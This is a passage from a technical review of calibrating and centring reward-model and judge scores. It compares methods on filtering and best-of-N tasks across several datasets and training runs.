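Ma and colleagues learn such a map from raw scores to observed success rates, and the map also depends on the process reward model's internal representation of the prefix. The map is the slope of a convex function, a curve that bends only upwards, so it never decreases and the predicted quantiles can't cross. A developer can ask for any quantile level without retraining.

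Using the full distribution also changes the number of attempts to sample. Suppose a problem's success probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The average is 0.5, so the original formula gives 7 attempts at C = 0.99, but those 7 attempts would include a correct answer only 76% of the time. Ma and colleagues instead average the chance of at least one correct answer, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, over the possible values of p, which gives 38 attempts.

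They compared optimal transport with their own version of quantile regression. Their version fits a single linear layer with 11 quantile levels to the frozen process reward model, whereas Park and colleagues fine-tuned part of the network. The table shows how much each method changed the Brier score relative to the uncalibrated scores, averaged over the same six policies.

| Process reward model | MATH500, optimal transport | MATH500, quantile regression | AIME, optimal transport | AIME, quantile regression |
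|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM | −44% | −25% | −66% | −47% |
| ReasonEval | −18% | −21% | −44% | −36% |
| Shepherd | −6% | +16% | +52% | +62% |

Optimal transport did better in five of the six comparisons, but the choice of prediction favoured it. Ma and colleagues used the average of the distribution for optimal transport and the median for quantile regression, and the average is the best single guess under squared error. If 40% of similar prefixes always succeed and the rest always fail, predicting the average of 0.4 gives a Brier score of 0.24, while predicting the median of 0 gives a worse score of 0.4. The MATH500 results also include the problems used for training, so AIME is the cleaner test.

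The AIME errors remain large. With Qwen-PRM and R1-Qwen-7B, optimal transport reduced the Brier score from 0.716 to 0.295. Park and colleagues reported 0.414 before calibration for the same pair, so the two papers' figures aren't comparable. If the success rates match Park and colleagues' figures, always predicting the average success rate would give less than half the Brier score of optimal transport for all six policies.

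Ma and colleagues state that their method requires a process reward model that already ranks prefixes reliably, because calibration inherits its ranking. This makes sense because two distributions can match even when individual prefixes don't. If the prefix that scored 0.9 in the example always failed and the one that scored 0.7 succeeded half the time, an order-preserving map would still send 0.9 to 0.5 and 0.7 to 0. The internal representation can help only if it separates such cases.

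Their results fit this condition poorly, however. ReasonEval made best-of-64 worse than a single attempt, yet optimal transport cut its Brier score from 0.711 to 0.219 with R1-Qwen-7B on AIME. In Park and colleagues' best-of-64 test, Shepherd raised the same policy's AIME accuracy from 14% to 30%, but optimal transport increased its Brier score from 0.172 to 0.466. Best-of-64 tests only the ranking of finished solutions to one problem, so Shepherd may be worse at telling hard problems from easy ones. Shepherd's much lower initial error on AIME may also matter, because a map learned on MATH, where success is common, could have pushed its scores up. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to a change of problems.

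### Doing without labels for each policy

Both methods need a new set of labelled continuations for each policy. A policy keeps changing during training, so labels for continuations from the initial policy gradually go out of date. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measures calibration on one small model's own answers as the model changes.

Qiao and colleagues lower the score instead of collecting labels from the new policy. They train several scoring heads on one network, weight them by their estimated reliability, and then multiply each head's weight by exp(−score / b), where a smaller b gives a stronger correction. If two equally reliable heads output 0.8 and 0.4, setting b = 0.5 lowers the combined score from 0.6 to 0.52. On four image-based benchmarks, the full method reduced the average Brier score from 0.209 to 0.173 and raised best-of-16 accuracy from 55.0% to 56.5%. The correction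 can't take the combined score below the lowest head's score. It also can't raise scores, which a policy stronger than the one used to produce the training labels would need.

*V₀* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes the policy an explicit input instead. Its model takes a list of problems that a policy has already attempted, each marked 1 for success or 0 for failure, and predicts the policy's success probability on a new problem. When the policy changes, a developer updates the list rather than retraining the model.

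Such a model can lower its training loss just by learning that policies with good records usually succeed, while ignoring the new problem. To prevent this, the researchers add a Bradley-Terry loss that compares a problem the policy solved with one it failed. Any amount the model adds to all of one policy's scores cancels in this comparison, just as a prompt's offset cancels between two responses. They also keep an ordinary probability loss, because the comparison alone would leave each policy's overall success rate undetermined. The model makes its prediction before the policy writes anything, so the prediction can be used to set the number of samples for best-of-N but not to choose which half-finished solutions to keep.

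## Whether a correction holds on new prompts, tasks and models

A correction that helps in one experiment may have no effect in another, or do harm. Papers use "transfer" for four different tests of whether a correction still works, and each depends on a different factor staying constant.

| What changes | What must stay the same for centred or quantile scores to help | What must stay the same for a fitted correction to help |
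|---|---|---|
| The prompts, but not their source | The balance between arbitrary offsets and real differences in quality between prompts | The success rate at each score |
| The task | The same balance, under a new definition of quality | The success rate at each score, under a new definition of success |
| The reference policy | Which prompts the reference policy answers well | Nothing, unless the correction uses reference scores |
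| The policy in training | The reward model's errors, which must be alike on the policy's responses and the reference samples | The success rate at each score |

Centred and quantile scores contain no fitted numbers. A developer samples new reference responses for every new prompt, so these scores can always be calculated, though they may not improve anything. A fitted correction reuses numbers from old data, which can be wrong for new data. For example, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted a raw-score threshold to half of one dataset's prompts, aiming to keep 30% of responses. It kept 26% to 35% of the responses to the other half, but for most reward models it kept a far larger share of a second dataset, as described earlier.

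The direct evidence covers few tasks. Researchers have tested centring as a filter on three, and have followed a calibration through training on only one, mathematics.

### Judging a filter by what it keeps

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's protocol, Poolwise, measures filtering directly. After a filter keeps the highest-scoring 30% of a pool of responses, Poolwise averages their quality, using labels that don't come from the reward model. They tested six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on preference pairs (two Skywork models and one Tulu model) and three trained on ratings of single responses (ArmoRM, URM and DPA).

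| Dataset | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Responses kept | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 378 user requests | 4 | 454 | One person's helpfulness rating, 0 to 4 |
| RoSE | 500 news articles to summarise | 8 | 1,200 | Share of a reference summary's facts included |
| IFEval | 541 requests with explicit instructions | 6 | 974 | Whether a program finds every instruction followed |

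On HelpSteer, random selection averages a rating of 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings themselves averages 3.73. Selecting by raw scores averages 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model, and so achieves roughly half of the possible improvement over random selection.

### Centring kept worse responses

The researchers then subtracted the mean score of separate reference responses, twelve per prompt on HelpSteer and RoSE and six on IFEval. The table shows how this changed the quality of the kept responses, with 95% intervals.

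| Reward model | HelpSteer rating | RoSE share of facts | IFEval pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | −0.333 (−0.430 to −0.229) | −0.025 (−0.040 to −0.009) | −0.096 (−0.132 to −0.059) |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | −0.264 (−0.379 to −0.174) | −0.052 (−0.073 to −0.033) | −0.087 (−0.124 to −0.048) |
| Tulu 3 | −0.148 (−0.253 to −0.079) | −0.007 (−0.020 to +0.005) | −0.095 (−0.143 to −0.048) |
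| ArmoRM | −0.128 (−0.216 to −0.068) | +0.003 (−0.007 to +0.015) | −0.059 (−0.107 to −0.013) |
| URM | −0.150 (−0.225 to −0.073) | −0.024 (−0.036 to −0.011) | −0.101 (−0.142 to −0.058) |
| DPA | −0.066 (−0.134 to −0.018) | −0.009 (−0.014 to −0.001) | −0.107 (−0.160 to −0.058) |

Centring made the selection worse in 17 of 18 comparisons, and in 16 of them the whole interval lies below zero. On HelpSteer, the Skywork V2 model lost about three-quarters of its advantage over random selection, with losses at every retention rate from 10% to 70%. Two LLM judges also selected worse responses after centring, Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 0.098 points and Claude Haiku 5.5 by 0.215. WildReward, the reward model trained to put different prompts on one scale, selected responses that were worse by 0.165 points.

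The size of each loss follows from a simple identity:

change in average quality = share of responses replaced × (quality of newcomers − quality of those they replace).

For Skywork V2, centring replaced half of the kept responses. The responses it added had an average rating of 2.65, while those it removed averaged 3.31, so the average rating of the kept responses changed by 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. For four of the six reward models, the added responses were worse than the average response in the pool.

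Centring doesn't change the ranking of responses within a prompt, so the whole loss comes from the change in how many responses the filter takes from each prompt. After centring, the filter took 29 to 102 fewer responses from the third of HelpSteer prompts with the best-rated answers, and 28 to 91 more from the third with the worst-rated answers.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also calculated how much raw-score selection could gain from better choices of how many responses to keep from each prompt. Choosing the best number for each prompt, while keeping each reward model's order within prompts, would raise the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48. Correcting the order as well would add only 0.035 to 0.055. These figures probably exaggerate what a developer could achieve, because the calculation finds the best numbers using the same noisy ratings that measure the improvement. They still suggest that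 most of the possible improvement in filtering would come from better comparisons across prompts.

### Real differences between prompts

Centring removes real differences in quality between prompts along with the arbitrary offsets, as in the earlier example with two prompts. On IFEval, all six responses passed on 218 prompts, and all six failed on 54. The 218 easy prompts supply 1,308 passing responses, so a perfect filter could fill all 974 places from them without ranking the responses to any one prompt. Centring makes such prompts harder to recognise, because good reference responses raise the mean that it subtracts.

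A simplified model shows when centring is worthwhile. Suppose a score is the sum of three independent parts: the typical quality of responses to the prompt, with variance P, the response's quality relative to that, with variance W, and an arbitrary offset, with variance O. Suppose also that the reference responses are good and bad on exactly the same prompts as the pool's responses. Centring then leaves only the quality relative to the prompt. The correlation with true quality is √((P + W) / (P + W + O)) for raw scores and √(W / (P + W)) for centred scores, so centring raises it only if

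O > P · (P + W) / W.

On HelpSteer, 26% of the variance in human ratings lies between prompts, so P = 0.26 and W = 0.74. Removing the offsets would improve the correlation only if their variance were above 0.35, which is larger than the variance of the real differences between prompts. Errors in the reward model's ranking within prompts would raise this threshold. If P is zero, removing any offset improves the correlation.

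HelpSteer2, a later dataset with two responses per prompt, is close to that last case, because almost none of the variance in its ratings lies between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the score of the other response to the same prompt. The correlation between scores and ratings rose by 0.01 to 0.03 for four of the six reward models. On HelpSteer, the same kind of correction lowered the correlation for all six, by 0.08 to 0.15. The model predicts this pattern, but the average rating of the top 30% of HelpSteer2 responses fell for every reward model, by 0.01 to 0.24.

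A single response is a poor baseline, though. When both responses to a prompt are good, each looks average compared with the other, so the filter may reject both. Centring on many independent reference samples would be a fairer test on HelpSteer2, but the study doesn't report such a test.

How much reward scores vary between prompts is a poor guide to whether that variation is useful. On HelpSteer, 45% to 65% of the variance in reward scores lies between prompts, compared with 26% for human ratings, yet keeping that variation gave better selections than removing it. When every response was rescored under one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", instead of its own prompt, scores still varied substantially between the original prompts. But the correlation between a prompt's mean score and its mean human rating fell from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. Much of the variation therefore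 comes from the responses' text alone, while the useful part depends on how the responses fit the prompt.

### Letting data choose the correction

A developer can subtract only a fraction of the reference mean. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried fractions from 0 (raw scores) to 1 (full centring) in steps of 0.1, and chose the one that worked best on half of the HelpSteer prompts. The best fraction was 0 for every reward model on both halves, except for Tulu on one half, where it was 0.1.

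They also fitted a formula that gives the two parts of the score separate weights:

predicted rating = a + b₁ · (r − m) + b₂ · m,

where r is the response's raw score and m is the prompt's mean reference score. Equal positive weights reproduce the raw order, and b₂ = 0 gives the centred order. If the offsets were mostly noise, a small b₂ should therefore improve the selection. Fitted on half of the prompts and tested on the other half, the formula changed the average rating by −0.011 to +0.018 compared with raw scores. A logistic version and a version that adjusts for the prompt's text did no better overall. The largest gain from any version was 0.024, with an interval from −0.022 to 0.051. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski conclude that these calibrators show "no clear held-out improvement over raw scores".

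Each fit used only about 190 prompts, so a larger dataset might reveal a small gain. But the same data were enough to detect harm from centring, since a predictor that used only the centred score lost 0.08 to 0.35 points.

For both Skywork models, even a predictor that used only prompt-level information did better than one that used only centred scores, averaging 3.05 against 2.94 for one model and 3.15 against 2.95 for the other. For this filter, knowing which prompts tend to get good responses was more useful than knowing how each response compares with the reference samples.

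None of these tests used quantile scores, which would probably lose the same information.

### A different reference policy

Changing the reference policy doesn't always change which responses the filter keeps. If a new reference policy scores 2 points higher on every prompt, every centred score falls by 2 and the selection stays the same. The selection changes when the new policy is better on some prompts and worse on others, or when the reward model overrates its style more on some prompts than on others.

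Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared six reference responses per prompt from each of three small models. The table shows the change in average HelpSteer rating from raw scores.

| Reward model | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | −0.359 | −0.288 | −0.256 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | −0.350 | −0.251 | −0.209 |
| Tulu 3 | −0.192 | −0.183 | −0.103 |
| ArmoRM | −0.192 | −0.106 | −0.095 |
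| URM | −0.242 | −0.139 | −0.088 |
| DPA | −0.108 | −0.082 | −0.022 |

The average rating fell with all three reference policies, although the interval for DPA with Phi includes zero. The size of the drop depended on the reference policy. For URM, the drop was almost three times as large with Qwen's responses as with Phi's.

The reference policy also changed which responses passed. Using only the six Qwen responses, instead of all twelve from Qwen and Llama, replaced 11% to 17% of the selection. Using only the six Llama responses replaced 9% to 25%. Using three from each replaced just 3% to 6%, so the source of the samples mattered more than their number. A developer who publishes a filtered dataset should therefore name the reference policy and its decoding settings along with the reward model.

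InfAlign proves that the win rate doesn't depend on the reference policy, but only for wins measured by the reward model's scores. This result uses HelpSteer ratings, which come from people, so the two don't conflict.

### Choosing a reward model by what it selects

Instead of correcting the scores, a developer could choose a reward model whose raw scores already filter well. The study chose among nine scorers in two ways, by accuracy at ranking responses within prompts and by the average rating of the responses each scorer selected. Choosing by average rating on half of the HelpSteer prompts gave a rating 0.040 points higher on the other half than choosing by accuracy, with an interval from 0.007 to 0.079.

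The gain comes from a single decision. On one half of the prompts, both rules chose ArmoRM, so the difference was 0. On the other half, the rule based on within-prompt accuracy chose DPA and the rule based on selected quality chose ArmoRM, which did 0.079 better on the held-out prompts. The reported gain is the average of 0 and 0.079.

The result disappears when the researchers drop the 57 prompts whose four responses all have the same rating, because both rules then choose the same scorer each time. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that these prompts matter in filtering, since four equally good responses should all pass and four equally bad ones should all fail. That is a good reason to keep them in the test, but a result that depends on one choice between two models needs repeating.

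### Learning the offset from ratings

Ratings of single responses can teach a reward model which prompts have good responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by splitting the squared-error loss for each prompt into two parts:

average of (score − rating)² = error within the prompt + (mean score − mean rating)².

If two responses to a prompt have ratings of 4 and 2 and scores of 5 and 3, the error within the prompt is zero and the error in the mean is 1. The researchers trained one set of reward models on the full loss, a second with the mean ratings shuffled between prompts, and a third without the term for the mean. They trained on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts and tested on 1,123 others.

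| Reward model with 1.7 billion parameters | Average rating of kept responses | Pairs ranked correctly within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct means | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| Shuffled means | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| No mean term | 3.226 | 76.1% |

Training with the correct means raised the average rating by 0.118 (interval 0.072 to 0.160) compared with training without the mean term. The improvement appeared in all five training runs, and a smaller, 0.6-billion-parameter model gave a similar result. The reward model trained without the mean term was the most accurate within prompts but the worst as a filter.

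The benefit also carried over to another dataset. Reward models trained on HelpSteer2 ratings and tested on HelpSteer selected responses rated 0.180 points higher than those selected by Bradley-Terry models trained on the same pairs. Part of that gap may come from using ratings instead of preferences, but correct means also beat shuffled means by 0.078. Centring also lowered the quality of the responses these models selected. The method requires ratings of individual responses, which many preference datasets don't contain.

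### Effects beyond the filter

Better-rated training data may not produce a better language model. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a pool of responses once by raw scores and once by centred scores, then trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on preferences from each set. The two sets shared a little under half of their responses. Neither of two LLM judges preferred one trained model over the other, and each won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the starting model.

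This test could hardly have detected a difference, because training barely improved the model with either set and the judges were unreliable. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, one judge gave a consistent verdict on only 22% to 27% of prompts and the other on 8% to 12%.

Centring should be more useful when developers compare average scores from different prompts, because offsets can distort those averages. The researchers gave five small language models different mixes of prompts and ranked the models by average reward. They compared this ranking with a large judge's ranking on the full set of prompts, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Centring raised tau by at most 0.10 for the twelve reward models they tried, and every interval included zero. No estimate was negative, so centring may help slightly, but five language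 models give little evidence either way.

### A calibration that lasted through training

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* tests a different kind of correction on a policy that changes. Its judge is a language model with about 26 billion parameters and an output layer trained to choose between named options. The judge receives a mathematics problem and an answer, without the answer key, and outputs a probability p that the final answer is correct. The researchers ask the question with the options in both orders, average the two results, and compute

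reward = σ(a · log(p / (1 − p)) + b).

They fitted a = 1.04 and b = −0.56 to 1,024 labelled answers written by four other models. These values turn a probability of 0.80 into 0.71. They then kept both values fixed and used the reward to train Qwen3-1.7B with Dr. GRPO, the version of GRPO that only centres rewards.

This is outcome calibration, so it requires labels but no reference samples. It applies the same increasing function to every score, which preserves the order of responses both within and across prompts. A filter of fixed size would therefore select the same responses before and after. This means outcome calibration can't cause the losses that centring did on HelpSteer, but it can't improve such a filter either. It helps when the score's actual value matters, for example when a developer wants to keep answers with at least an 80% chance of being correct.

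Over 100 training steps, the policy wrote 25,600 answers, which the researchers checked against the answer key. The judge's expected calibration error on these answers was 0.074. In a separate training run, the error was 0.141 for a softmax judge, which used the same underlying language model but took its probabilities from the model's ordinary predictions of the option letters. The first judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout its run, so the gap didn't grow as the policy changed.

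The comparison shows that one judge did better than the other, but it doesn't show whether calibration helped. The researchers fitted the same formula to the same labels for both judges, and they don't report either judge's error on the policy's answers without it. The run was also a mild test of drift, since over 100 steps the policy's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8% and its answers became about a quarter longer. The results come from one run of one small policy on one task, and the company that built the judge did the research.

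Lower calibration error didn't clearly produce a better policy. Training with the softmax judge reached 75.5%, and the difference of 1.3 points has an interval from −0.5 to 3.1. Dr. GRPO centres scores within each group of answers, which cancels any amount by which a judge underrates the whole group. Also, 57% of the groups contained only correct or only wrong answers, which left little for either judge to distinguish.

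### When the success rate changes

The same frozen calibration did worse on hard problems. In another run, the researchers trained the policy only on the 1,758 problems that it had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The average predicted probability of success was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The calibration error rose to 0.11, and the judge went from slightly underconfident to overconfident.

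A change in the base rate, the overall share of correct answers, could explain both errors. Suppose correct answers to new problems get the same range of scores as correct answers did in the calibration data, and likewise for wrong answers. By Bayes' rule, a developer should then multiply the odds of each prediction by

new odds of success / old odds of success.

In the calibration data, 36% of answers were correct (odds of 0.56), compared with 17% on the hard problems (odds of 0.20). The odds of every prediction on the hard problems should therefore be multiplied by 0.20/0.56, or about 0.36, which turns a probability of 0.50 into 0.27. In the main run, the policy was probably correct more than 36% of the time, so the frozen calibration should have given probabilities that were too low, and it did.

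The hard-problem results fit this explanation fairly well. A change in the base rate alone wouldn't affect the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. This chance was 88% on the calibration task and 89% on the hard problems. In the main run it was 96%, so the scores of correct and wrong answers must have changed there as well.

The researchers also applied the mathematics calibration to answers in four other fields. The table gives both judges' expected calibration errors before and after it was applied.

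| Field | Answers correct | Decision judge, before | After | Softmax judge, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (used for fitting) | 36% | 0.084 | 0.048 | 0.133 | 0.062 |
| General exam questions | 48% | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| Instruction following | 50% | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science | 39% | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Code | 60% | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

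The fitted numbers reduced the decision judge's error in all four new fields but increased the softmax judge's error in each, so a calibration that transfers for one judge may harm another. The decision judge was least reliable on code, where only 74% of the answers with an original probability above 0.9 were correct. Refitting on 100 labelled programs lowered its error on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

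### Accurate averages can hide errors

A calibration can also fail when the mix of prompts changes, even if the success rate on each kind of prompt stays the same. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the cause with a weather forecast. The forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on two kinds of day, but it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other. If both kinds are equally common, it rains on 30% of these days overall and the forecast looks calibrated. If only the drier kind occurs the next month, the forecast is 10 percentage points too high.

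A judge can have the same problem if its scores are too high on algebra and too low on geometry. To stay calibrated under any mix of the two, it has to be calibrated on each separately. To measure this, a developer has to know which kinds of prompt matter and have enough labels for each. Thies and colleagues also examined reward models and found that better calibration usually accompanies higher benchmark accuracy.

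Some decisions don't require calibrated probabilities. In *Value-Conditioned Proposal Acquisition for Test-Time Reasoning*, Li and Xu (2027) fitted three success predictors to a Llama model's mathematics answers, then used them unchanged with models from two other families. The method uses the predictors to decide whether to accept the most common answer so far, sample more answers or consult a specialist model. Li and Xu note that the predictors only have to rank these options correctly after costs are subtracted. On MATH-500, the method beat the best competing method by 15.6 to 20.8 points with the three 8-billion-parameter models. Much of this gain came from consulting the specialist, so the gain doesn't measure how well the predictors transferred.

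Adjusting for base rates or kinds of prompt isn't enough if the judge treats a new policy's answers differently. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that programs would pass their tests, and the researchers calibrated its estimates to actual test results. They then checked the calibration on each policy, and it failed for two, including GPT-4o-mini, which was judging its own programs. For two policies that passed the check, calibration with about 50 labels reduced the error by 18% compared with raw judge scores. That figure excludes the policies that failed, so a developer who skipped the check couldn't count on the same improvement.
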